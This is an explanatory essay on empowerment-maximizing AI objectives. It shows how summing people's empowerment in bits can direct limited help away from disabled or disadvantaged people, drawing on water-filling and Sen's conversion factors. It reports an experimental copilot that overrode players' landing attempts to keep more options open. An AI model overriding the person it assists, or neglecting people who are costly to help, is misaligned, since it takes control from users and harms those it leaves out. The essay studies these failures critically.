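# How an empowerment-maximizing AI would favor the people who are cheapest to empower

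## Empowerment, and an AI that tries to raise it

In AI research, empowerment is a measure of how much a person's actions can determine what happens. Some researchers propose building AI systems that try to raise it. Such a system would widen the range of things a person can bring about, rather than work out what the person wants and provide it.

The proposal began with one assistant and one user, and it is harder to apply when several people need the same assistant. Suppose an AI assistant has ten hours to divide between two people. One is a programmer with the skills and machines to turn each hour of help into many new things she could build or run. The other has a severe motor impairment and controls a computer with a single switch. An hour of help for him goes mostly into tuning the switch and gives him a few more reliable commands. An assistant told to maximize total empowerment has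 a clear reason to spend all ten hours on the programmer. The strength of that reason depends on how the assistant measures empowerment.

### Control, measured in bits

The original measure dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, went looking for a general rule of behavior that would suit any animal or robot. They summed theirs up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." To turn the slogan into a number they borrowed from the mathematics of communication. A telephone line is a channel: a sender puts in a signal and a receiver gets a possibly garbled version of it. The channel's capacity is the most information that the received signal can carry about the sent one, whatever way of sending the sender picks. Klyubin and his co-authors put a sequence of actions in the sender's place, and in the receiver's place what the agent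 senses some steps later:

E = max I(A; S)

A is the sequence of actions, and S is the later sensed state. I is the mutual information between them, meaning how much, on average, knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions.

Empowerment is measured in bits. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same result has zero bits. An agent that can reliably force the world into either of two distinguishable states has one. With reliable control, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can reach, so each doubling adds one bit. Going from two outcomes to four adds one bit, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. The effect of an hour of help therefore depends on how many options the person already had. Ten new options add a lot of empowerment for someone who had two and almost none for someone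 who had a thousand.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the idea with two agents in separate locked rooms, one of whom has a key. Suppose each room has four places that its occupant can reach at will and tell apart. Each occupant then has log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the key gives access to twelve more places, the keyholder can reach sixteen, which makes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The key adds 2 bits even if she never leaves her room, because capacity depends only on what she could do.

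In the 2005 experiments, an agent on an open grid could step to any of four neighboring cells or stay put. It could reach 5 cells within one step and 61 within five, which gave it an empowerment of 2.3 and 5.9 bits. Klyubin and colleagues then added a box. A fixed box blocked some paths and slightly lowered five-step empowerment nearby, to 5.86 bits at the lowest. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent then controlled where the box ended up as well as its own position. This gain disappeared entirely if the agent could not sense the box.

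So a figure in bits always depends on which outcomes one has decided to count as different. In *Empowerment*, a companion paper of the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. The two differ only if one attends to the hands and not just the page.

### What people could do and what they actually do

Capacity is hard to compute in any rich environment, and an assistant sees only how people use their actions, never the best use they could make of them. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers et al., 2024) therefore drops the maximum. It defines effective empowerment as the information that a person's actions carry about later states, given how the person and the assistant actually behave, summed over time with later moments discounted.

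A person can have high capacity but zero effective empowerment. For example, someone who can leave a hall by any of four doors, each leading somewhere different, has a capacity of 2 bits. Her effective empowerment is also 2 bits if she uses all four doors equally often, but it is zero if she takes the same door every day, because an observer who knows her habit learns nothing new by watching her.

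Yang and colleagues use the locked rooms as an example of effective empowerment, and they say that the agent with the key has more of it even if that agent never chooses to leave. That seems right if empowerment means capacity, but it is hard to reconcile with the definition they go on to use. They calculate empowerment from actual behavior, so a key the agent never uses adds nothing to the result.

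### Counting goals

Neither measure takes account of goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, consider this a defect, because power is arguably the ability to attain goals. They start from a wide list of possible goals, each of which is a set of states of the world that a person might want. For each goal they compute a number C, the discounted chance that the person would attain the goal by pursuing it. C is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the expected value of C at the next step, multiplied by a factor γ a little below 1. With γ at 0.99, a goal that a person is sure to reach in ten steps has a C of about 0.90, and a goal out of reach has a C of zero.

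One person's power, which they write I_h, then combines all the goals:

I_h = log₂ Σ C^ζ

The sum runs over every goal on the list. The measure is roughly the logarithm of the number of goals the person could attain, so it can be called goal-count power. If someone can choose with certainty among k goals, k terms equal 1 and the person has log₂ k bits. The older measure gives the same figure when the person can reliably bring about any of k outcomes.

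The exponent ζ (zeta) must be greater than 1 to reward reliability. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, gives an example. One person can choose between two certain outcomes. Another can choose between two coin tosses, each with two possible results, so she has four possible outcomes but at best a one-half chance of getting any particular one. With ζ = 1, the sums are 1 + 1 = 2 and 4 × ½ = 2, so both people have one bit of power. With ζ = 2, the value Heitzig and Potham favor, the first sum is still 2, but the second falls to 4 × ¼ = 1. Since log₂ 1 is zero, the second person has no power by this measure, because she can't make sure of any of the four outcomes. Her channel capacity would still be one bit, because she can choose which coin to toss.

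C also depends on a model of how people behave, including their mistakes. As a menu grows, a fallible person becomes less likely to pick the item that serves the goal, and past a certain length, extra items lower that person's goal-count power. An assistant that maximized capacity would keep adding items anyway. Two people with identical menus can also have different goal-count power if the AI's model predicts that one will make more mistakes.

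### Helping without knowing what people want

These measures are all attractive because the assistant doesn't need to know the user's goal, which it is likely to get wrong. Assistants are usually built to infer that goal from the user's behavior and then help with it. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that controls four doors. If the person wants door C but the robot guesses B, the person is stuck. A robot that tries to raise the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person would not fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

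Simulations by Du and colleagues support this account. In one, heavy blocks surround a simulated person in the middle of a grid, and only the assistant can move them. When the assistant had two candidate goals, including the true one, goal inference succeeded every time, in about 2.6 steps on average. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. Typically, it failed because the assistant put a block on the true goal and the person waited beside it, giving no further clue. The empowerment assistant succeeded in every trial but took 4.8 steps. Du and colleagues reasonably conclude that an assistant should infer the goal when it can do so accurately.

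They also tried the idea on 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player must set down an unstable craft between two flags. A software copilot shared the controls. For speed, it estimated empowerment crudely, by measuring how widely the craft's final positions scattered over ten random continuations. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with this copilot and 17% with one that lacked the empowerment term. When the researchers gave the term too much weight, the copilot overrode the player's attempts to land and hovered, because a craft in the air has more places left to go than one on the ground.

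Myers and colleagues applied the approach to richer simulations, including a cooperative cooking game. In the game's cramped kitchen, their assistant helped a simulated cook reach an average score of 91, compared with 69 for an assistant that acted at random. They also proved that, over a long enough horizon, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on a person's average reward. The proof makes the large assumption that people's possible wants are spread evenly over all the states of the world. The paper itself gives a good example of what this leaves out. A couple who have a child can take far fewer kinds of vacation, but nobody wants an assistant that steers them away from parenthood for that reason.

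Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) makes the boldest case for this approach. Cannell argues that knowledge, health, wealth and influence are useful for nearly any ultimate aim, so an AI that increases them serves people whatever their aims turn out to be. He concludes that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values: "It simply needs to empower us." One reader objected that such an AI would want people to accumulate resources and never use them. Cannell agreed that a long view favors saving, and suggested either making the AI only as patient as humans or letting it use learned human values for the short term. The second suggestion requires some of the knowledge of human values that the proposal was meant to do without.

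### From one person to many

Early researchers wrote little about the many people "us" includes. Cannell suggests that an empowering AI might empower all of humanity, or animals too, depending on how broadly it recognizes agents, but doesn't explain how the AI should divide limited help among them. Myers and colleagues assume a single human and warn that, given past inequities in the distribution of power, anyone who uses their method must take care in choosing whose empowerment to maximize.

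Heitzig and Potham took up the question in their 2025 paper and its 2026 successor. Both papers combine the power of a whole population into one objective, with extra weight for the people with the least power. The work is still theoretical. They study small idealized situations and leave tests with real people to future work.

No system now in use is known to maximize a population's empowerment. A search of research preprints from June 2025 onward found three relevant papers, the two by Heitzig and Potham and the one by Yang and colleagues, none of which describes a deployed system. In the paper by Yang and colleagues, a simulated assistant serves a single user while the researchers track what happens to a bystander. The search did not cover company documents, so an unannounced product remains possible. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes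 a language-model coding assistant built on the empowerment principle, but it too works for one person at a time, a programmer.

The simplest way to extend the idea to many people is to add up their bits. Help is whatever limited resource the AI spends on people: computing time, money, attention, equipment. A person's yield is the number of bits that person gains from one more unit of help. If E₁(x₁) is the empowerment of the first person after x₁ units of help, and so on for n people, the sum objective is the instruction to

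maximize E₁(x₁) + E₂(x₂) + … + Eₙ(xₙ)

while the total help x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ stays within the budget. Every bit has the same weight, whoever gains it. The addition assumes that bits are comparable between people, so that one more for the programmer is worth exactly as much as one more for the man with the switch.

Suppose the programmer's yield is one bit per hour, so each hour doubles the number of outcomes she can choose between, and the man's is a fifth of a bit per hour, so each hour gives him about 15% more outcomes. Spending ten hours on the programmer adds ten bits, splitting them evenly adds six, and spending them all on the man adds two.

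## How a limited budget goes to the people who gain most per unit

The programmer gets all ten hours because an hour spent on her always adds more bits than one spent on the man with the switch. Usually, though, the gain from each hour changes as a person receives more hours, which makes the best division harder to see.

Suppose an assistant has drawn up a plan under which Ben gains 0.5 bits from his last unit of help, while Ana would gain 0.8 from one more. Moving a unit from Ben to Ana raises the total by 0.3 bits, so the plan was not the best one. The same argument rules out any plan in which one person's yield is higher than that of somebody else who is still receiving help. Under the best plan, then, everyone who gets help has the same yield, which we can call λ (lambda), and anyone who gets nothing would gain λ or less from a first unit. If E′ stands for the yield, the conditions are:

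E′ᵢ(xᵢ) = λ if xᵢ > 0

E′ᵢ(0) ≤ λ if xᵢ = 0

These conditions don't depend on how much empowerment a person already has. If the next unit of budget would add the same amount to someone with 20 bits as to someone with 1 bit, the AI has no reason to prefer either person.

A simple way to find the best plan is to hand out the units one at a time, always to whoever gains most from the next one. If Ana's first three units are worth 2, 1 and 0.5 bits and Ben's are worth 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2, a budget of three units goes to Ana, Ana and Ben, for a total of 3.8 bits. Fox (1966), in *Discrete Optimization Via Marginal Analysis*, gave versions of this rule for problems with one constraint. Federgruen and Groenevelt (1986), in *The Greedy Procedure for Resource Allocation Problems*, trace the basic proof to work by Gross in 1956 and extend it to more complicated constraints. With a single budget, the rule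 always finds the best plan as long as no unit is worth more to a person than the unit before it, a condition that some kinds of help don't meet.

### When yields stay constant

The programmer and the man with the switch each gained a constant amount per unit of help. The same is true of Ana, who gains 1 bit per unit, and Ben, who gains 0.25. With a budget of 10 units, an AI that maximizes the sum of their gains gives Ana everything, for a total of 10 bits, while an equal split would produce 6.25 bits.

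Ben would get nothing even from a budget of 10,000 units, because Ana's yield never falls. If his yield were 0.99, the optimum would still give Ana everything, although an equal split would lose only 0.05 bits out of 10. A tiny error in measuring either yield could then reverse the allocation.

Most things become less useful as one gets more of them, and a constant yield in bits is an even stronger assumption than usual, because ten more bits means 1,024 times as many options. But Heitzig and Potham point out a plausible case of constant yields, in which a person pays other people to make independent choices in his or her favor. Suppose Ana hires helpers, each of whom can do either of two things at her direction. Every new helper doubles the number of combinations she can bring about, which adds one bit, so the tenth helper adds as much as the first. If Ben has to pay four times as much per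 helper, perhaps because few people understand his speech, his yield is a quarter of hers.

### Diminishing yields and water-filling

More often, each unit of help does less than the one before. Communications engineering has a standard model of this, and it carries over easily because empowerment is itself a channel capacity. The model treats each person as a Gaussian channel, in which random noise with a bell-shaped distribution blurs the effects of what the person does. With p units of help, the person's empowerment is

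E = ½ log₂(1 + g p)

where g is the strength of the help's effect relative to the noise. Roughly speaking, the person can produce √(1 + gp) outcomes that are reliably distinct. If gp is 15, that makes 4 outcomes, or 2 bits.

The yield is about 0.72 ÷ (1/g + p), so equalizing yields means equalizing 1/g + p. The budget behaves like water poured into connected vessels whose floors stand at different heights, each at 1/g. The water fills the deepest vessel until it reaches the next floor, then fills both together, and continues this way as it reaches higher floors, which is why engineers call the method water-filling. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) gives a formula in which each channel receives the water level minus the height of its floor, or nothing if the floor is above the water.

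Suppose Ana has a g of 10, Ben has 1, and a third person, Cleo, has 0.1, so their floors are at 0.1, 1 and 10. Out of a budget of 1, the first 0.9 goes to Ana and brings her level with Ben's floor. They share the remaining 0.1 equally, so Ana ends up with 0.95, Ben with 0.05 and Cleo with nothing. Cleo gets something only if the budget exceeds 18.9, because raising the water to her floor takes 9.9 for Ana and 9 for Ben.

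| Budget | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Total bits, sum objective | Total bits, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.29 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.73 | 1.29 |
| 5 | 2.95 | 2.05 | 0 | 3.27 | 2.89 |
| 18.9 | 9.9 | 9 | 0 | 4.98 | 4.79 |
| 100 | 36.9 | 36.0 | 27.0 | 7.82 | 7.80 |

Cleo is excluded because the budget is small, and the argument for excluding her weakens as it grows. An equal split reduces total empowerment by about a quarter with a budget of 1, by 4% with 18.9, and by almost nothing with 100. Beyond 18.9, the three share every further unit equally. But Ana stays 3.3 bits ahead of Cleo however large the budget grows, which means she can produce about ten times as many distinct outcomes.

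Researchers already use water-filling to calculate the empowerment of a single agent. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, break a robot's influence on its surroundings into parallel channels and divide a fixed amount of power among them, noting that some channels may get none. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, still do the calculation this way. This is harmless within one robot, because if a weak joint gets no power, the robot as a whole loses nothing by relying on its other channels. The sum objective applies the same arithmetic to a population, where each channel is a person and some people may get none of the budget.

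The size of the budget can also change who gets more of it. Salge and his co-authors noticed a similar effect in a simulated pendulum, which had little empowerment hanging at rest when its motor was weak but high empowerment there when the motor was strong. With little power, only the best channel counts, but with more power the others matter too. The same can happen between people. Suppose Ana still has her one channel with a g of 10, and Dev has ten separate channels with a g of 1 each, perhaps ten everyday tasks where help is moderately useful. Ana gets all of a budget of 0.9, but if the budget is 11.9, she gets 1.9 and Dev gets 10.

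### What happened on wireless networks

Wireless engineers know the effects of this rule well, because a base station has to divide its transmission power among many users. Water-filling gives the highest total data rate. In *Target-Rate Least-Squares Power Allocation over Parallel Channels*, Krishnamachari (2026) compares it with other methods and notes that it gives more power to stronger channels and always uses the whole power budget. The rule sets no point at which a user has enough, since one more unit of power always increases the data rate. Krishnamachari's method sets a target rate for each channel and can leave power unused once every channel has reached its target.

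Huang and Lu (2019), in *Achieving Large Sum Rate and Good Fairness in MISO Broadcast Communication*, compared four ways of dividing a base station's power among users. When power was scarce, maximizing the total data rate gave users with weak channels no power, so they received no data. Huang and Lu judged this method the least fair of the four. When power was plentiful, all four methods gave users similar rates, just as the two totals in the table's last row are nearly equal.

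A weak user can still get a share. *Throughput Maximization in Wireless Powered Communication Networks* (2013) considers two users, 5 and 10 meters from an access point that sends them energy by radio and receives their data. The far user collects less energy and needs more of it to send a signal back. Maximizing total throughput gave the near user a much higher rate, which the paper calls "notably unfair". When the two rates were made equal, each user got less than half of the maximum total.

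Engineers have generally treated such results as a reason to use some other rule. Huang and Lu say that people can reasonably disagree about accepting a slightly lower fairness score for a slightly higher total, but they call a scheme with the highest total and a fairness score of 10% "totally unacceptable." But Shum and Sung (2006), in *On the Fairness of Rate Allocation in Gaussian Multiple Access Channel*, proved that one popular compromise rule can reduce the total to nearly 1/K of its maximum when K users share a broadcast channel. They also found that when users transmit to a common receiver, each with their own power, the fairest allocation also achieves the highest total.

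The comparison with phones probably makes the sum objective look better than it is. Someone with a weak signal can often walk to a better spot, and the network will then serve them. Cleo's g may be low because of an impairment or a lack of schooling, and she can't fix either by moving.

### Help that does nothing until there is enough of it

Some help has no benefit until enough of it has been given. A custom eye-tracking controller is useless until somebody has bought it, mounted it and calibrated it to its owner. Suppose Ben gains nothing until he has received 6 units of help, and then gains 3 bits at once. Everyone else gains a steady 0.4 bits per unit, and the budget is 10 units.

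The marginal rule gives Ben nothing. His first unit would add no empowerment, while a unit given to someone else adds 0.4 bits, so all ten units go to other people for a total of 4 bits. The optimal allocation gives Ben 6 units, which add 3 bits, and gives the remaining 4 to other people, which add 1.6, for a total of 4.6 bits. In this case, efficiency can't justify neglecting Ben, because maximizing total empowerment requires helping him.

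The rule fails because Ben's sixth unit is worth more than his first five, which breaks the condition the proof requires. Treating his 6 units as a single block fixes this. The block yields 3 bits, or 0.5 per unit, which is more than the 0.4 the others gain. If the others gained more than 0.5 per unit, or if the budget were below 6, leaving Ben out would maximize the total.

An AI system could easily make this mistake, since many planning methods improve things one step at a time. Salge and his co-authors describe controllers that pick whichever action leads to the highest empowerment at the next step. They warn that such a controller will miss a sudden gain, such as discovering an object it can move, unless the action sequences it examines are long enough to reach that gain. For Ben, they would have to cover all 6 units. An assistant that decides each hour who would benefit most from that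 hour would never give him all 6.

An experiment by Chung and colleagues shows how a planner can get stuck in this way. They used pendulums that started hanging down, and rewarded the planner only when a pendulum was within a narrow cone around the upright position. Swinging a pendulum up takes several moves, and the planner gets no reward until the pendulum reaches the cone. With this reward alone, the planner failed to swing the pendulums up. Adding an empowerment term gave the planner something to aim for on the way, and across the tasks they tried, the combination matched or exceeded the success rate of either objective by itself. The task doesn't involve dividing help between people, but it has the same structure as Ben's problem.

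Equal division also works poorly when someone needs a minimum amount before gaining anything. If Ben and Ana are the only people sharing the budget, an equal split gives each of them 5 units. Ana gains 2 bits and Ben gains nothing, which is the lowest total of the three plans. If Ana is replaced by someone just like Ben, each person needs 6 of the 10 units, so the assistant can help at most one of them.

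The sum objective can lead an AI to treat identical people very differently when each unit of help is worth more than the last. Heitzig and Potham consider two people who would gain the same number of bits from the same resources. Under the sum objective, all splits are equally good if every unit is worth the same, but if each is worth even slightly more than the last, the best choice is to give everything to one person. Under Heitzig and Potham's own objective, which gives extra weight to people with little power, an AI would generally split the resources equally even if each unit were worth somewhat more than the last.

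### Help that adds a few options

So far the sum objective has mostly worked against people who are hard to help. The logarithm in the measure can reverse this when help adds a fixed number of options, such as two more places a person can reach. Two more options add 1 bit for someone who has 2, but only log₂(1,002/1,000), or about 0.003 bits, for someone who has 1,000. The sum objective therefore favors the person with few options, who gains nearly 350 times as much from the same help.

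The best division is again water-filling. In *Water Filling in Communications*, Gowers, Hill and colleagues work through a textbook example in which a channel's rate is log(α + x), where α is a fixed starting level and x is the power the channel receives. If α is instead the number of options a person already has and x is the number that help adds, the same formula gives the person's empowerment. Each person's existing options now set the floor, so the person with the fewest options has the lowest floor and gets help first.

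Suppose three people have 2, 10 and 1,000 options, and the budget covers 20 more. The first 8 go to the person with 2, so that the two poorest people have 10 each. They split the other 12 equally and finish with 16 each. The person with 1,000 options would get nothing unless the budget exceeded 1,988. The total gain is about 3.7 bits, compared with 2.9 for an equal split among all three. In this example, maximizing the total gives the same result as maximin, the rule that makes the worst-off person as well off as possible.

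The tilt remains even when costs differ greatly. Two more options might cost fifty times as much for the person with 2 options as for the person with 1,000, because the equipment has to be specially made. Spending on the person with 2 would still produce about seven times as many bits per dollar.

The tilt toward people with few options depends on measuring empowerment in bits. If the assistant added up the number of options instead, two more would count the same for everyone, and it would help wherever its budget added the most options. The tilt comes from the logarithm, not from concern for the badly off, and it applies only to help that adds options one by one.

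### Who is cheapest to empower

Because a bit is a doubling, the sum objective gives help to the person whose options would grow by the largest percentage. For a person with 1,000 options to match one with 2, the same unit of help must bring 500 times as many new options. This favors people with few options, but their advantage can disappear quickly because independent choices multiply. Under one of the axioms behind Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person's power in a situation made of two independent parts is the sum of their power in each part. Suppose Ana already controls ten independent on-off switches, which give her 1,024 combinations. An eleventh switch adds another 1,024. Ben controls one switch, which gives him 2 options. A second switch adds only 2 more, but he gains exactly one bit, the same as Ana.

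Help of this kind favors neither Ana nor Ben, so the outcome depends on price. If a usable switch costs even slightly more to provide to Ben than to Ana, she gets all of them, as she did when yields were constant. Well-placed people are the cheapest to empower when help multiplies what they can already do and each doubling costs less to provide to them. A limited budget then leaves the others with nothing. People with few options become the cheapest to empower when help adds a fixed number of options at a similar cost for everyone, or when well-placed people have already received so much that their yields have fallen below everyone else's.

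When people start from similar positions, an AI that maximizes the sum of their empowerment may do little harm to any of them. In a preliminary simulation experiment by Yang and colleagues, an assistant that maximized only the user's empowerment reduced the bystander's in 106 of 110 randomly generated layouts. When the assistant instead maximized the sum of the two, weighted equally, the bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those 106 layouts and did not change significantly in the rest, although the user reached noticeably fewer goals. The user and the bystander moved about the same small grid, so neither was consistently easier to empower, which may be why the assistant did not sacrifice one for the other. People differ far more than these two agents did in the skills, tools and bodies they need to make use of help.

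## Why the same help gives people different amounts of control

Scholars who study disadvantage call such differences conversion factors. The idea goes back to the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, who argued in *Equality of What?* (1979) that people vary greatly in what they can do with the same goods. Equal shares of goods can therefore leave people very unequal in capability, meaning what they are able to do or be.

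Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, distinguishes between a bicycle, the transport it provides, the owner's ability to get around on it, and the pleasure the owner takes in doing so. For Sen, the standard of living lies in the ability to get around. Owning a bicycle isn't enough, because some owners can't ride. Pleasure is a poor guide too, because a cheerful person may be happy even when they can't go anywhere.

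Empowerment, like capability, depends on what people can do with the help they get, so an AI that maximizes it would see no benefit in giving someone a bicycle they can't ride. But Sen thought that a disabled person's difficulty in converting goods into capabilities could be a reason to give that person more resources. He also noted that one could use an index of basic capabilities much as utilitarians use utility, judging each person's claim by how much meeting it would add to the index. An objective that adds up people's empowerment in bits works this way, so it treats poor conversion as a reason to give someone less.

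### Bodies, rules and roads

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) defines a conversion factor as the degree to which a person can turn a resource into a functioning, something the person actually does or is. Personal factors include physical condition, reading skills and intelligence. A bicycle gives a lot of mobility to someone who learned to cycle as a child, but little to someone who never learned or who has a physical impairment. Social factors include laws, norms and discrimination, such as a custom that keeps women from cycling. Environmental factors include climate, roads, buildings and communications. A bicycle is less useful where there are no decent roads.

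The same entry adapts an example from Sen's 1979 lecture. Two people have the same resources, but one uses a wheelchair. She can go only where a wheelchair can go, and she has to spend much of her money on the chair, which leaves less for other things. Sen similarly argued in 1983 that older or disabled people may need considerably more resources than others to get around and take part in community life, even though they need no more food.

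An impairment can also reduce what a person earns. *Earning and Conversion Handicaps and the Welfare Economics of Disability* (2012) takes up Sen's later distinction between this earning handicap and a conversion handicap, which makes it harder to turn resources into the life a person wants. Someone with both can afford to buy less help herself and gains less from each unit of help an AI gives her.

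The same resources can give a person less control even if nothing about her changes. Sen observes that when most families own cars, public transport may be poor, so a family without a car may be less able to travel than it would be in a poorer society. AI could have the same effect. If a city office closes its counter and answers questions only through a chat assistant, a resident who can't use the assistant can no longer get answers from the office.

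### What an hour of AI help depends on

Suppose an assistant offers everyone in a town an hour of advice on finding better work. To benefit, a resident needs a device she can operate and an internet connection good enough to use the assistant. She has to share a language with the assistant and with the employers it recommends. She needs enough confidence with software to correct the assistant when it misunderstands her. She also needs money for the course it suggests, time to attend, and an employer willing to hire her.

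Her skills are personal factors, the network is environmental, and the employer's attitude is social. Language is partly personal and partly social, since it depends on which languages she speaks and which ones developers and employers choose to support. Money and time are resources rather than conversion factors in Sen's sense, but a shortage of either reduces the value of the advice in the same way.

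*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI tool that selects diabetes patients for a program of home-delivered meals. Patients without secure housing may have no freezer or microwave, so the meals could do little for them. Patients who can't travel to places that sell nutritious food could gain more, because delivery removes that obstacle.

A similar list applies to governments on a larger scale. A 2019 United Nations plan for sharing the benefits of AI, which Ratti (2025) discusses in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, covers infrastructure, data, human capabilities, and laws and policies.

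Lack of time can also force people to choose between options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor single parent who could take a job or care for the children at home, but not both. An assistant that treated these as two independent yes-or-no choices would count four combinations, or 2 bits. Since the parent can't do both, only three combinations are possible, or about 1.6 bits.

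### When one factor is missing

Because a person usually needs all these things together, her yield behaves roughly like a product:

yield = b × f₁ × f₂ × … × f₆

Here b is the yield of someone who has everything the help requires. Each f is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how well the person meets one requirement: device, connection, language, money, time or confidence. Suppose b is one bit per hour. Someone who scores 0.9 on all six gains about 0.53 bits per hour. If her connection score drops to 0.05, she gains only 0.03, and perfect scores on the other five would raise that only to 0.05. Several moderate shortfalls can have a similar effect. A person who scores 0.7 on everything gains 0.12 bits per hour, less than a quarter of the gain for someone who scores 0.9.

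The encyclopedia's discussion of voting shows how one missing factor can prevent a person from voting. One woman has the legal right to vote but lives 200 kilometers from the polling station and has no transport. Another lives near a polling station in a country where women may not vote. Since neither can vote, an assistant that compares the candidates for them doesn't give them any more power through voting.

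Simply multiplying the factors together underestimates how much control help gives when people can get around a missing factor. A neighbor can translate, a library can provide an internet connection, and money can often buy time. How much control the person gains then depends on the best workaround available to them, and people with money and helpful friends tend to have more workarounds.

A single factor can produce the hundredfold difference between Ana (g = 10) and Cleo (g = 0.1) in the water-filling example. Cleo could match Ana in schooling, money and everything else, but have one factor of 0.01 because the available software barely responds to the switch she uses. If somebody fixed the software, the same help would give her as much control as it gives Ana.

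Suppose Ana and Cleo share a budget of 10 units. An AI that takes their yields as given gives 9.95 units to Ana and 0.05 to Cleo, for a total of 3.3 bits. If it first uses 4 units to fix the software, Cleo's g rises to 10, and splitting the remaining 6 units equally produces almost 5 bits. The repair would raise the total even if it took 8 of the 10 units.

This argument for the repair depends on diminishing yields. If Ana gained a constant one bit per unit, an AI that maximized the sum would have no reason to bring Cleo up to the same rate, because it could already get that rate by helping Ana. It would fix the software only if Cleo would then gain more per unit than Ana and the budget was large enough for the extra gain to make up for what the repair used. An AI that hands out one unit at a time could also miss a worthwhile repair, just as it would miss Ben's eye-tracking controller.

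### Is a low yield a fact about the body?

One could describe Cleo's problem as a fact about her body or about the software. Writers on disability have long argued over a similar choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Justice* (2013, revised 2026) describes a medical model and several versions of a social model. On the medical model, disabled people's limits result mainly or entirely from their impairments. On the social model, they arise mainly because social practices and the built environment exclude people with certain physical or mental characteristics. Some versions emphasize prejudice, while others emphasize a poor fit between people and their surroundings, like the one left-handed or very tall people experience.

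Few people defend either model in its extreme form. Most supporters of the social model accept that some impairments would limit people even in welcoming surroundings. Fibromyalgia, for example, causes pain and can affect a person's energy unpredictably. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, notes that some critics also question the line between the body and society, arguing that what counts as an impairment may itself depend on a society's history and culture.

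If the medical model is right, the yields an AI measures mostly reflect its users' bodies. The AI might still raise a low yield through treatment or a device, but if neither is available at a reasonable price, the sum objective gives it no reason to help someone whose yield stays below everyone else's. If the social model is right, yields largely reflect decisions by designers, employers and officials, and an AI that treats them as fixed would neglect people further because they were excluded in the past. Before concluding that the man with the switch is expensive to help, the AI would need to work out what it would cost to change the software and buildings around him.

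But the choice between the models doesn't settle what the AI should do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that medical treatment may be the best response to a disadvantage that society causes, and that people may have a claim to help with a disadvantage that society did not cause, such as damage from a hurricane. Under the sum objective, the cause of a low yield matters less than whether anyone can raise it, how much that would cost, and how many people would benefit. Adapting a program for one switch user also helps every later one, so an AI that counts the whole cost against the first user will greatly overestimate the cost of helping him.

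Some barriers are hard to remove even with extra money. Lundgard mentions employers who reject workplace changes for disabled workers as "unreasonable." An AI that treats this barrier as fixed will estimate a low yield from helping the worker, and under the sum objective it may move its help to someone the employer treats better. Some differences in yield would remain even without prejudice, because people's needs can conflict and no environment suits everyone equally.

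### Little power and a high yield

Empowering disabled people does not always take more resources than empowering others. Sen argued that utilitarianism could shortchange disabled people, but he added that someone who is worse off overall does not necessarily gain less from one more unit of income. When incomes are equal, that person may even gain more.

A paralyzed woman who is fully conscious but cannot signal to anyone has zero empowerment, because her intentions make no difference to what happens around her. If a sensor detects a small eye movement that she can make at will, she can answer yes or no. One reliable answer gives her 1 bit. Ten in a row give her 1,024 possible messages, or 10 bits, provided that people respond differently to each message. A person who starts with 1,000 options would need more than a million to gain 10 bits. Even if the sensor is expensive, it may well add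 more bits per dollar than anything the AI could do for the programmer.

Her gain also depends on the sensor's accuracy. Each answer carries about 0.53 bits if the sensor misreads one in ten at random, and about 0.92 bits if it misreads one in a hundred. Her gain depends on other people too, because even a perfect sensor gives her almost no extra control if nobody asks her questions or acts on her answers.

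An impairment can be the reason a tool helps someone so much. *Envisioning Communities* (Bondi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of visual question answering, in which an AI system answers questions about an image. A blind person could use it to find out which of two medicine bottles she is holding, while a sighted person can read the labels without it. The same blind person might gain nothing from a program that presents its results only as unlabeled charts. An AI therefore needs to estimate a yield for each combination of person and help, rather than a single score for each user, which would hide gains like hers.

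Bondi and colleagues use the system to illustrate what AI can add. The example does not establish how much blind people gain from such tools in practice, or how many can get and use one. Sen's argument does not settle this either, since it shows only that a person with little power may have a high yield. An AI would have to measure yields to know whom the sum objective favors.

### When developers assume that everyone is alike

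Ratti and Graves argue that AI developers often overlook differences in conversion factors. A bicycle greatly expands what people can do in the Netherlands, which has good cycling infrastructure, but may add nothing in a desert. They want developers to ask what users must already have to benefit from a tool, and then check how the design deals with those requirements.

Ratti and Graves's main evidence is a widely used American health-risk algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined in 2019. The algorithm used health spending as a stand-in for health risk. This works reasonably well for people with access to care, but people without insurance, a stable income or a nearby clinic may spend little even when they are very sick. The algorithm wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients, although its predictions of spending appeared fair. Ratti and Graves conclude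 that the developers had assumed conversion factors were the same for all users.

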